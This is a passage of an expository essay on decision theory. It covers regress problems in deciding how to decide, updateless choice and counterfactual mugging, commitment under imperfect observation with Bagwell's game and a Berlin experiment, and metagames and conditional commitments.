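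The proof assumes that thinking takes no time or effort and that the agent compares acts by v at every level. After the examination, a causal decision theorist does not compare them by v, because she holds the contents of the box fixed. Her answer depends on when she chooses, whatever the level of the choice. Choosing a rule instead of an act after the examination would not help her, because she would choose a rule that took both boxes. But if she could choose her act before the examination, by signing an irrevocable order for one box, she would sign.

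Levels do matter if the payoff depends on something besides the act. In the alphabetical problem the payoff depends on the rule, and in Kavka's toxin puzzle it depends on the intention. If someone paid only people who choose alphabetically and did not adopt the habit for the money, the rule for adopting rules would matter too. For any level, one could invent a game in which that level affects the payoff, so no finite number of levels is enough for every game. Levels can also matter when two players respond to each other's policies, as Nigel Howard found for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

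### Deciding how to decide

Thinking takes time and effort, which leads to a regress that economists and philosophers have studied in problems without a Predictor. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. An obvious remedy is to account for the time and effort of thinking when choosing the best way to decide, but that choice requires thought as well.

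In *Deciding How to Decide*, Smith (1991) asked whether there is a regress problem here. People do stop somewhere in daily life, and in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin (2014) takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an example in which one act pays $100 and another pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the number, but she does not know whether it is prime. If she thinks the chances are even, each act has an expected value of $100. If she found out before choosing, she could expect $150, so she should pay up to $50 for the computation. But she may not know what the computation costs. Suppose it is equally likely to cost $10 or $90. Finding out the price would let her buy the computation only if it costs $10, so she should pay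 up to $20 to find out. She may then have to ask what that inquiry would cost.

Lipman asks whether a model can include all the agent's options, all her uncertainty about them and every way she has of reducing that uncertainty. He starts with the available acts and adds every procedure for learning which of them is best, such as running a program and acting on the result. She will be uncertain about these procedures too, so he adds procedures for learning about them, and so on. The regress ends if it reaches what Lipman calls a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every procedure for dealing with uncertainty about its own members.

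Collecting the options from all the finite levels into one set does not, in general, produce a fixed point. For example, a procedure that computes something about each level in turn, starting from the lowest and continuing without end, uses information from every level. It therefore doesn't belong to any single level, and the collected set leaves it out. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the collected set, adding more levels and collecting them again. Mathematicians count such steps with transfinite ordinals, which continue after all the finite numbers.

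Lipman proves that the construction eventually reaches a fixed point. A single procedure can generate only so many histories of computation, and he assumes a limit on how many parts of the agent's uncertainty one computation can draw on. In a long enough series, each procedure therefore uses only levels below some point in the series, so the set already includes it. Without any limit on the computations, there would be more of them than the agent's uncertainty could represent, and no fixed point would exist. With stricter limits, such as a maximum number of steps and finitely many possible results at each step, the ordinary infinite series is enough to reach a fixed point.

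In Lipman's model, the theorist, not the agent, works through the levels of the regress. Lipman proves that a fixed point exists but does not show how to construct it, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. He then assumes that she chooses the option she perceives as best, since he sees no other way to explain her choice. Some uncertainty always remains, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about that same procedure.

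Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, considers people who do not know which decision theory is right. Someone torn between CDT and EDT needs a way to weigh them, and may also be unsure which way of weighing them is right. Trammell looks for conditions under which the successive levels of uncertainty converge. To illustrate, the advantage of taking one box differs by $800,000 between CDT and EDT. If the candidate answers at each level disagreed by half as much as those at the level below, twenty levels would reduce the disagreement to less than a dollar.

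These regresses arise because each new level brings new options or new doubts. A new level brings neither if the problem is decision-determined, thinking is free, and the agent compares acts by v, so that agent can stop at the bottom level.

### Descriptions

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, let alone solve it. They start with someone who faces the two boxes but doesn't believe that the contents depend on a prediction. She should obviously take both, but she isn't facing Newcomb's problem. To face it, she has to believe that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take.

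She believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take, and they ask in which circumstances she will take them. The forecast cannot be about the original circumstances, where she had no such belief. They argue that "these circumstances" is no answer either, because the description was supposed to specify what these are. So "how many boxes she will take" must mean "how many boxes she will take when she believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take". This longer phrase ends in the same words, which need the same expansion, and so on forever.

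The expansion would stop if she believed that the Predictor had forecast two boxes, but then she would also believe that the opaque box was empty, and taking both would again be trivially right. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that the description is either trivial or infinitely long, and that nobody can understand an infinitely long one. Changing the prizes or the Predictor's accuracy makes no difference.

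They find a similar regress in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. One player's payoff depends on whether the other cooperates. They claim that a rational player cooperates only if she believes her opponent will. The payoff then depends on what one player believes about what the other believes, and so on without end. They say this regress does not arise in the repeated game, because a player can sensibly begin by cooperating and then copy her opponent's last move, whatever she believes about him.

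But on the standard view, a rational player defects in the one-shot game even if she is sure that her opponent will cooperate. Maitzen and Wilson note that their claim is still true if no rational player ever cooperates, because a conditional with an impossible first half counts as true. In that case, her act does not depend on her beliefs about her opponent, so the chain of beliefs never starts. Yudkowsky, who does not accept the standard view, stops the chain differently. If both players reason alike about a symmetrical problem, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, so they can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

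Maitzen and Wilson consider three objections. One is that Newcomb's problem doesn't need the idea of prediction. It requires only that the million is probable given that the agent takes one box and improbable given that she takes both. They reply that she would need some reason to believe this, which the story of the Predictor was meant to supply. They also say the regress reappears in the probabilities. A probability conditional on taking one box is undefined if the probability of taking one box is zero. They say a rational agent will give taking one box zero probability unless she accepts the conditional probabilities, and she can accept those only if she gives taking one box a probability above zero.

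Here the two attitudes depend on each other, but an agent who has both breaks neither requirement. An agent who is still making up her mind also usually gives each act a probability above zero.

A referee objected that all game theory is circular, because it treats a player as rational if he maximizes his payoff on the assumption that the other player is rational. Maitzen and Wilson answer that this would be useless as a definition of "rational", since nobody could understand it without already knowing what the word meant. They are right about that definition, but game theorists can define an equilibrium without it, as a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. In Conitzer's example, two comparisons are enough to show that Up is the best reply to Left and Left is the best reply to Up, so no infinite series is needed.

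The remaining objection is that people seem to understand the idea of an all-knowing God who foresees what they will do given their belief in his foresight. Maitzen and Wilson reply that they do not claim to understand it, and that a problem no clearer than divine omniscience is in a poor state. They add that a description can look comprehensible without being so. For example, on one view, every word in "This sentence is false" has a meaning but the sentence expresses nothing.

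### Whether a finite description is enough

Self-reference causes trouble in "This sentence is false," but not in every case, so one has to check whether anything satisfies the self-referential statement. The equation x = 1 + x/2 has exactly one solution, x = 2, even though repeatedly replacing the x on the right with the whole right-hand side gives an endless sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on. The equation x = x + 1 also refers to its own unknown, but it has no solution. Both equations can be expanded forever, so the length of the expansion does not show which one has a solution.

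Newcomb's problem passes this check. Let G be a situation in which an agent faces the two boxes and knows that the Predictor has forecast what she will do in G. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes in G and an evidential decision theorist takes one, and a forecast can be correct in either case. Both kinds of agent can therefore satisfy the description of G, although it refers to itself. The description leaves open which kind of agent is rational, as a statement of the problem should.

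The check can fail if both boxes are transparent. An agent might take one box when she sees that the other is empty, and both when she sees the million. If the Predictor forecasts one box, it puts in the million and she takes both. If it forecasts two boxes, it leaves out the million and she takes one. Neither forecast can be right, so this case does resemble "This sentence is false". In the usual problem the agent cannot see whether the million is there, so she cannot make her choice depend on it.

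Experimenters can also identify the circumstances without describing them in full. Shafir and Tversky gave finite instructions to 40 people, who then made their choices. If asked when the forecast applies, the experimenter can answer "when you have read this sheet". Maitzen and Wilson might say that the participants only thought they understood, but it is hard to see what the participants had failed to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point by Daniel Nolan, that an infinite series of descriptions is not worrying in itself if a single state of affairs makes them all true. It would be worrying if the descriptions were meant to explain an idea the reader lacked, but most readers already know what a forecast is.

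Slezak shares Maitzen and Wilson's view that the question has no right answer. He treats the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma that the agent plays against herself. When she draws the game as a tree of moves, the Predictor's part of the tree contains a copy of her own choice, so she ends up reasoning about the reasoning she is doing. He quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who came to compare such problems to Escher's staircase, where people keep climbing and arrive where they started. But Slezak's diagnosis fits a Predictor with occult powers better than it fits Neal's statistical Predictor, because nobody could build Escher's staircase, while Neal's Predictor needs only a survey and a table of results.

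In his 2012 article, Burgess tried to re-establish the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Graham Priest. His two stages suggest a further reply to the regress. The Predictor gathers its information at one time and the agent chooses at another, and one can state both facts briefly without listing all the agent's beliefs about the forecast.

### Choosing from an earlier standpoint

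The series of dates still leaves some agents with no chance to commit themselves, and one proposal is that they should act as if they had committed. In updateless choice, which Wei Dai introduced on LessWrong in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she had her present information. A policy assigns an act to each thing the agent might learn, so an updateless agent still uses evidence. She carries an umbrella when it rains, because doing so was the best policy before she knew the weather. But she does not drop a policy just because her evidence shows that it will leave her worse off this time.

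An updateless agent takes one box even if the Predictor made its forecast before she was born. Arbital describes such an agent as choosing as if she controlled everything logically correlated with her actions. A CDT agent that has rewritten itself chooses this way only for things causally downstream of the first rewriting. The updateless agent does not need to have done anything before the examination, because she uses the earlier standpoint only to evaluate policies.

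The idea has a stranger consequence in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in the same year. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the rules and asks for the $100.

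Paying will not bring her anything now. CDT recommends refusing, and so does EDT, because she already knows that the coin landed tails. Before the toss, however, and with a predictor that never errs, the policies were worth

V(pay on tails) = ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

V(refuse on tails) = $0

An updateless agent therefore pays. The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it is right with probability R about either kind of agent, a policy of paying is worth R × $10,000 − $5,050 more on average than a policy of refusing. The difference is positive whenever R is above 0.505, and it is $3,950 at R = 0.9.

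A causal decision theorist would have bound herself to pay if she could have done so before the predictor examined her and before she learned how the coin fell, even if it had already been tossed. The second condition doesn't apply in Newcomb's problem, where she only needs to commit herself before the examination.

The argument from riches is also weaker here. Among people whose coin landed tails, those who refuse are always $100 better off than those who pay. Payers do better only on average across both possible outcomes of the toss, one of which did not happen. A critic can ask why the agent should give up real money for winnings she might have had. A defender will answer that the agent would have wanted a policy of paying before the toss and has since learned nothing suggesting the coin was unfair. Meacham's cohesive decision theory would support paying, because it evaluates strategies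 using the agent's initial beliefs.

### Which standpoint is earliest

Before the toss, the agent already knew a good deal, including which predictor she was dealing with. Suppose she instead judges her policy from an earlier time, when she did not know this. She thinks she will meet the mugger with probability M, and that with probability N she will instead meet a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the mugger. The policy of paying is then worth M × $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth N × $10,000, so refusing is better if N is more than 0.495 times M.

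From the later standpoint, she knows she has met the mugger, so the other being is irrelevant and she should pay. From the earlier standpoint, whether she should pay depends on how likely she thought she was to meet the other being, which she never met. Like the demon in Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, this being responds to a choice she never faces. An updateless agent who once thought it might exist has to include it in her calculation, even if, as Yudkowsky could argue, it is an unfair test of a decision theory.

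She might go back further, to her birth or to a standpoint with no evidence. She would then need prior probabilities, the ones she starts with before any evidence. A programmer could give a program such probabilities, but probably no human being has ever had a complete set. Even if she had one, she could not have chosen it by reasoning from an earlier standpoint, because she would have had no earlier beliefs to reason from. The series stops there because there is no earlier standpoint, which does not show that it has stopped in the right place.

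The choice of standpoint is harder when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose the mugger replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, offering the $10,000 if the digit is even and asking for the $100 if it is odd. The digit turns out to be odd. Someone who has not computed it might assign each possibility a probability of one half, which would make the policy of paying worth $4,950. From a standpoint that includes all of mathematics, the digit is certain to be odd, and the same policy is worth −$100.

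The agent cannot start from a standpoint without any mathematics, because she needs arithmetic to work out which policy is best. She has to use some mathematical facts and treat others as unknown. Lipman models a person who has not worked out the consequences of what he knows as someone who assigns positive probability to logically impossible states. One could describe the agent's earlier standpoint in the same way, but this would not determine which mathematical facts to treat as unknown.

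A simple compromise is to ignore what she has observed but use everything she has calculated. She would then pay when the mugger tosses a coin and refuse when he uses a digit that she has already computed. But before computing the digit, she would again have had a reason to commit to paying.

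## When a commitment is predicted and not seen

An agent can commit herself in time and still gain nothing if the party she wants to influence never learns of it. Thomas Schelling held in 1956 and 1960 that a commitment works by being communicated. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) take two conditions from him: the agent must be unable to go back, and the news must reach her rival reliably. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give the example of a player who hands her decision to a representative under an irrevocable instruction. This meets the first condition, but she meets the second only if her rival learns the instruction.

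A Predictor learns about the agent without anyone having to send it a message, which seems to make the second condition easy to meet. But what it learns is usually imperfect. If it is right nine times in ten, it has something like a noisy observation of her commitment, and game theorists have found that even slight noise can matter a great deal.

### Writing the commitment into the game

In the 1990s the economist Ken Binmore complained that Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization assumes the power to commit instead of modelling it. Someone with a transparent disposition to cooperate can fix how she will act later, whatever the temptation, and can let other people see that she has done so. Binmore argued that if people have these abilities, choosing a disposition is itself a move, and a game theorist should include it in the rules of the game. The larger game may well have cooperative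 solutions, but it is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma. Describing dispositions as transparent does not give people these abilities if they lack them.

A defender of Gauthier might not mind which game it is, as long as people really play it. But the complaint suggests a useful procedure, which is to list the commitments as moves, specify what the other player observes of them, and look for the equilibria.

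### A leader whom the follower sees imperfectly

Models of commitment usually assume both that somebody moves first and that the next player sees exactly what she did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated the two assumptions and asked what is left of the first mover's advantage when the view is imperfect. His example, as Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets it out, has the following payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell:

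| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

S stands for Stackelberg and C for Cournot, the economist whose model has competing firms choose at the same time. Each of the leader's payoffs is 3 higher than the row player's in Conitzer's example, and the follower again does best by matching her choice. She therefore gets 4 if they choose at the same time, and 5 if the follower sees her commit to S.

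Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, s or c, which is wrong with some small probability ε, and that he is certain the leader will play S. He plays S whichever signal he sees, because he puts a c down to error. The leader can therefore switch to C without changing his move and collect 6, so they cannot both expect her to play S.

If he is certain that she will play C, he again ignores the signal and plays C, and her best reply is C. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those in which neither player randomises), even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times.

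The argument fails when the signal is perfect, because c can never appear after S. A follower who sees c then knows that the leader did not play S, and he punishes her by playing C. If there is any chance of error, however small, a follower who was certain beforehand that she would play S will always attribute c to error.

A small cost of observing the leader has a similar effect. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that when followers face such a cost, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if nobody could observe the leader. A follower who already knows what he will find has no reason to look, and if the leader knows he won't look, she has no reason to play S.

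Economists have disagreed about whether a commitment can affect a game when the other party cannot see it. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that hiring a representative in secret could not really change a game's equilibrium. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could change the payoffs drastically, if one accepts only equilibria that meet a stricter standard called perfection.

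### Leaders who keep the follower guessing

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which a player randomises. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

At 10% noise, the leader in this equilibrium plays S with probability 0.9. The follower always plays S after the signal s, and plays S with probability 0.375 after the signal c. The leader's expected payoffs are then

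From S: 3 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.375) = 4.875

From C: 4 + 2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.375) = 4.875

She has no reason to prefer either act, so she is willing to randomise. The follower is also willing to randomise when he sees c. The chance that she played S and the signal was wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, and the chance that she played C and the signal was right is 0.1 × 0.9. These chances are equal, and his two replies have the same expected payoff.

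More generally, if the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and earns 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε). At 1% noise this is about 4.99, only 0.01 less than she would earn if the follower saw her move perfectly. Turocy computed the equilibria at each level of accuracy and found that this one exists only if the signal is right at least three times in four. (A signal that is wrong at least three times in four would work equally well, since the follower could reverse it.) Playing S instead of C lowers the leader's payoff by 1 if the follower's move stays the same, while getting him to play S raises it by 2. Even if he obeyed every signal, her playing S would raise the probability that he plays S by only 1 − 2ε. That increase must be at least a half to make up for the 1 she loses, so ε can be at most a quarter.

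With the prizes in Newcomb's problem, the same sum gives a threshold of 0.5005, the accuracy above which EDT favours one box.

In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only one time in ten and earns 4.125 at 10% noise. Theorists therefore need a reason to expect one of the three rather than the others. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that selects the one in which the leader nearly always plays S.

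Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, reached a result less favourable to commitment. They studied populations whose members gradually adjust their behaviour according to how well it pays, using the payoffs of Conitzer's example. If everyone continuously moves towards the best reply to what the others are doing, the population ends up at the Stackelberg outcome. Under every other process they examined, the population can settle on C and C, and in typical cases it settles nowhere else in the long run. In finite populations whose members make rare random changes, C and C is the long-run outcome if there are more than 1/ε people, or more than 100 at 1% noise.

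Their results concern how a population forms its expectations, so they do not show that a leader who faces a follower with favourable expectations will lose her advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied a wider class of games, with several leaders and followers, in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They found that, barring special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible with a perfect view remains possible when the view is slightly noisy.

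Bagwell's difficulty arises because the follower is certain what the leader will do, and a little doubt can remove the difficulty. Oechssler and Schlag mention Adolph's result that commitment works again if players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their choices. Suppose that a leader who means to play S plays C by accident with probability t. When the follower sees c, either the leader slipped and he read her move correctly, which has probability t × (1 − ε), or she played S and he misread it, which has probability (1 − t) × ε. The slip is more likely whenever t is greater than ε. He then has reason to act on the signal, so the leader has reason to aim at S. If the leader slips 2% of the time and the signal is wrong 1% of the time, her commitment works, although it would not work in any pure equilibrium if she never slipped.

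In a contest, the follower may also be able to pay for a more precise signal. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds that such contests have a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. Whether a cost of observation destroys that value therefore depends partly on which signals the follower can buy.

### A Predictor in the follower's place

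Suppose an agent must commit, before the Predictor examines her, to taking either one box or both. The Predictor reads her commitment correctly nine times in ten. It wants its forecast to be right, and it weighs the reading against its prior expectation. Taking one box then corresponds to S, taking both to C, and filling the opaque box to the follower's S.

If the Predictor is certain that everyone commits to taking both boxes, it treats any contrary reading as an error and leaves the opaque box empty. Although the agent's commitment is binding and the instrument that reads it is fairly accurate, committing to one box would get her nothing. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

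In the equilibrium that corresponds to van Damme and Hurkens's, she binds herself to one box with probability 0.9. The Predictor always fills the box if it reads "one box", and fills it with probability 0.99875 if it reads "two boxes". Her expected payoff is $999,875 whether or not she binds herself. So the same Predictor with the same instrument may be worth almost a million dollars to her or nothing, depending on what the Predictor expected.

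Neither figure is the $900,000 that a one-boxer expects in the usual problem, and the parallel fails here. Newcomb's Predictor, at the accuracy of 0.9 used earlier, correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. That stipulation implies that its forecast varies with the choice, whatever it expected beforehand. Bagwell's follower has no such fixed accuracy for each choice. In the equilibrium where everyone plays C, he is always right, but he would have been wrong about any leader who played S. The Predictor in the mixed equilibrium is right 90% of the time overall, but it correctly predicts only about one in 900 two-boxers.

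Bagwell's result is therefore no objection to binding oneself in Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually state it. A Predictor that fills the box exactly when it reads "one box" is like a follower committed to obeying the signal. Noise then reduces the value of the agent's commitment proportionally, from $1,000,000 to $900,000, rather than eliminating it.

But outside the thought experiment, an agent has to find out whether her Predictor works like that. She needs evidence that someone who unexpectedly committed herself would have got a different forecast. A long record of correct forecasts doesn't show this, because a follower who ignores his signals can have one too. Viger and colleagues' oracle Cassandra would not have changed her forecast for such a person, since she asked only whether the contestant was a graduate student in philosophy.

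### What people do with an imperfect signal

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's result at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. They paid players in German marks and rescaled Bagwell's payoffs for the leader. If both players chose S, the leader earned 4.80 and the follower 2.40. If only the leader chose S, she earned 1.60 and the follower 0.80. If only the follower chose S, the leader earned 6.40 and the follower 3.20. If both chose C, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. The instructions used neutral letters in place of S and C.

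In the main sessions, 120 economics students played five rounds, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level (0%, 1% and 10%). They kept their roles throughout, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In the sessions with noise, each leader wrote her choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote her true choice or the other one on the outside. The follower received the sealed envelope, wrote his reply on it and only then opened it. Another 22 students later played ten rounds at 10% noise.

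The number of leaders who chose S changed as follows:

| Noise | First round | Fifth round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | – |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | – |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | – |
| 10%, longer session | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The first round at 10% noise gives Bagwell's prediction some support, because most leaders played C. With experience they moved towards S. Over all rounds, both players chose S in 74% of games at 1% noise, compared with 69% without noise. Huck and Müller suspect that students in the session without noise got bored with such a simple game and chose C for a change. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* appeared in a journal in 2000 with four versions of the game, and again reported no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

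The followers' behaviour explains why the leaders learned to play S. In the pure equilibrium a follower ignores his signal and plays C, but the followers who saw the signal for S played C less than 8% of the time. They mostly treated the signal as the leader's actual move and responded to it. With 10% noise, a leader facing such followers can expect 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C.

Huck and Müller think that the experienced players may have reached van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds are consistent with it, but with only 11 or 20 leaders in a session, they are also consistent with many other explanations. The followers' choices fit it less well. At 10% noise, followers in this equilibrium play S after 37.5% of the signals for C. Across all rounds of both sessions at that noise level, they did so 10 times out of 84, or about 12%. This is not a clean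 test, because the same people made many of these choices, and some made them before they had much experience. Still, it looks as if most followers simply obeyed the signal.

If so, they behaved more like Newcomb's Predictor than like the follower in Bagwell's argument. A perfectly rational follower who was certain of the leader's choice would have ignored the envelope. These followers were probably never that certain, and many may not have considered ignoring it. *The Fragility of Commitment* similarly shows in theory that commitment regains its value when players are only boundedly rational. An agent who wants her commitment to have an effect may therefore do better against an ordinary reader of signals than against an ideally rational one.

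### Policies about policies

So far only one player has committed herself. In work published in 1971, Nigel Howard asked what happens if both players can have policies for responding to each other. He called the resulting games metagames and applied them to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This example uses the payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0 from the experiments on predicting cooperation, where a player who defects on a cooperator gets $3. As a first step, Column chooses a policy instead of an act. A policy specifies a reply to each of Row's two acts, so there are four: always cooperate, always defect, match Row's act, or do the opposite. At this stage, the only equilibrium still has both players defecting. If Row cooperates because Column is going to match her, Column would rather defect.

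Row then responds to Column's policy. She chooses an act for each of his four policies, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies of her own. She should cooperate against the matching policy, since cooperating earns her $2 and defecting earns $1, and defect against the other three.

Column will keep the matching policy only if no other policy earns him more than the $2 he gets from mutual cooperation. He could earn $3 if Row cooperated while he defected, so she has to defect against "always defect" and against "do the opposite". Her reply to "always cooperate" doesn't matter, because he would get at most $2. Two of her 16 policies meet these requirements, one for each reply to "always cooperate", and each forms an equilibrium with his matching policy in which both players cooperate. In the third and last equilibrium, Row defects whatever Column's policy is, and Column always defects.

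Column could then respond to Row's 16 policies, and so on without end. Howard showed that with two players, levels beyond the second add no new equilibrium outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is because a player at any level can defect unconditionally and be sure of at least $1, so no equilibrium has one player cooperating while the other defects. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which are both already equilibrium outcomes at the second level.

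A single agent in a decision-determined problem gained nothing by choosing a rule instead of an act, even at the first step. Here, with two players, two steps add something new because each player's policy gives the other a reason to change what he does. The regress of policies still has no end, but its first two levels are enough to show which outcomes the players could reach.

It is harder to say how two people could carry out such policies. Column responds to Row's act, and Row responds to Column's policy for responding to her act, yet the two are supposed to move at the same time. As Kalai and colleagues put it, a player cannot react to a choice the other has not yet made. Accurate predictions would solve this problem if Row could foresee Column's policy and Column could foresee Row's act. But Howard's equilibria include no account of where the predictions come from, so Binmore's complaint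 about Gauthier also applies to them.

### Making conditional commitments well defined

The content of a conditional commitment depends on what the other party has committed to. A shop makes one when it promises to match any competitor's price. If every seller makes this promise, undercutting wins no customers. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that charging the monopoly price can then become each seller's best strategy, whatever the others do.

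Two conditional commitments can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise the same item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each promise to do what the other does could both cooperate or both defect, and their promises don't determine which. If one promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of choices keeps both promises.

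Their remedy is to make a commitment depend on the other party's commitment, not on the resulting act. In the retailers' case, each advertisement would contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. The rules use only the posted prices, so neither retailer's final price depends on the other's final price.

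Moshe Tennenholtz had used a similar idea in 2004 for what he called program equilibrium. Two players simultaneously submit computer programs to act for them, and each program receives the other's text as input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both submit it, both programs cooperate. A player who submits anything else will face defection, so neither has a reason to change. The programs also stop running, which they might not do if each simulated the other to predict its output, because that simulation would contain a simulation of the first program, and so on.

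Kalai and colleagues give a less technical example. A divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can cooperate or be aggressive. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know one another's types. Either spouse may also act without a lawyer, but the other side's lawyer cannot tell in advance whether that spouse will cooperate or be aggressive.

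If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, both sides cooperate. A spouse who did anything else would meet aggression, so this is an equilibrium, and a flexible lawyer is never a worse choice than any alternative. The flexible lawyer resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who cooperates with her own kind, but hiring the lawyer is an explicit move, and the rules specify who can see it. A spouse who appears without a lawyer meets aggression even if she sincerely means to cooperate, because the other side's lawyer cannot observe her intentions.

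It is also an equilibrium for both spouses to choose tough lawyers, because neither could gain by switching alone. Conditional commitments make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, as in Howard's metagame. The spouses might reach the better equilibrium by talking first, even if nothing they said was binding. Kalai and colleagues think people who sign contracts solve the same problem this way, because a contract takes effect only if both parties sign the same one.

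Their main theorem extends the idea to every game with two players and finitely many strategies. For any such game, they construct a single set of commitment devices that can support every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least what the other cannot prevent him from getting. Using a device is voluntary, because each player can always choose to play the original game without one. Game theorists call such broad results folk theorems. They had long known a similar one for repeated games, but here the players meet only once.

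The theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's result because it lets the players randomise together. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, he gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get nothing. If they randomise independently, the best they can both do is fight with probability 5/8, which earns them 3.125 each on average. If a fair lottery chose which one gives way, they would average 5 each.

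The players can run the lottery without an outsider. Each submits a sealed 1 or 2 with his contract. Under the contract, one player gives way if the numbers match, and the other gives way if they differ. As long as one player picks his number at random, the other cannot shift the odds. If the contracts differ, each player does what he named in advance as his fallback, and here each would name fighting. A player who submitted a different contract could then get no more than 2.

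All these constructions assume that each side can read the other's commitment perfectly. Kalai and colleagues leave open what imperfectly observable devices could achieve, and Bagwell's result might suggest that any noise would ruin them. In the lawyers' case it need not. Suppose that each flexible lawyer misreads the other side one time in ten, that the two lawyers' errors are independent, and that the payoffs are again $3, $2, $1 and $0. Against a flexible lawyer, a spouse can then expect

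With a flexible lawyer: 0.81 × $2 + 0.09 × $3 + 0.09 × $0 + 0.01 × $1 = $1.90

With a tough lawyer: 0.1 × $3 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.20

Hiring a flexible lawyer is still better, because the other side's lawyer acts on what he sees even if his client is certain that he has misread it. Bagwell's follower could not commit to acting on his signal in this way. But the example also depends on which lawyers are for hire. A lawyer who looked flexible but was always aggressive would earn his client 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80, and if such lawyers were available, it would no longer be an equilibrium for both sides to hire flexible ones.

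## When both sides can commit and both can predict

The flexible lawyers help their clients because each lawyer can identify the other before acting. Two parties who commit themselves before either has read the other are in a worse position. The usual illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. Her payoff comes first in each cell:

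| | He swerves | He drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| She drives straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If she can commit and he can't, she throws her steering wheel out of the window where he can see it. He then gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves and she gets 3.

Now suppose that each must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other has done, and that two drivers who keep their wheels will both swerve. Let p be the probability that he commits. Her expected payoffs are

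Commit: 3 × (1 − p)

Keep the wheel: 2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

These are equal when p is ½, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver commits half the time, they crash in a quarter of games, and each expects 1.5. Each would get 2 if both swerved. There are also two equilibria in which exactly one driver commits, but the drivers cannot tell which of them it should be.

It is generous to assume that uncommitted drivers swerve, because a driver who expects the other to swerve would rather drive straight. Two drivers who have kept their wheels still have a game of Chicken to play, and its mixed equilibrium is worth 1.5 to each. Let v be the value of the game that follows if neither commits. Replacing the 2 in the second line with v gives p = (3 − v)/(4 − v), and the value of the longer game is

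3 / (4 − v)

With v = 1.5 this is 1.2, and the drivers crash 40% of the time. If they had a still earlier chance to commit, each would expect about 1.07, and with another before that, about 1.02. As the regress continues, the expected value approaches 1, which is what a driver gets by giving way immediately, and the probability of a crash approaches one half. An earlier chance to commit helps a driver who alone has it, but each one that both drivers have lowers the expected value for both.

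### Committing before thinking

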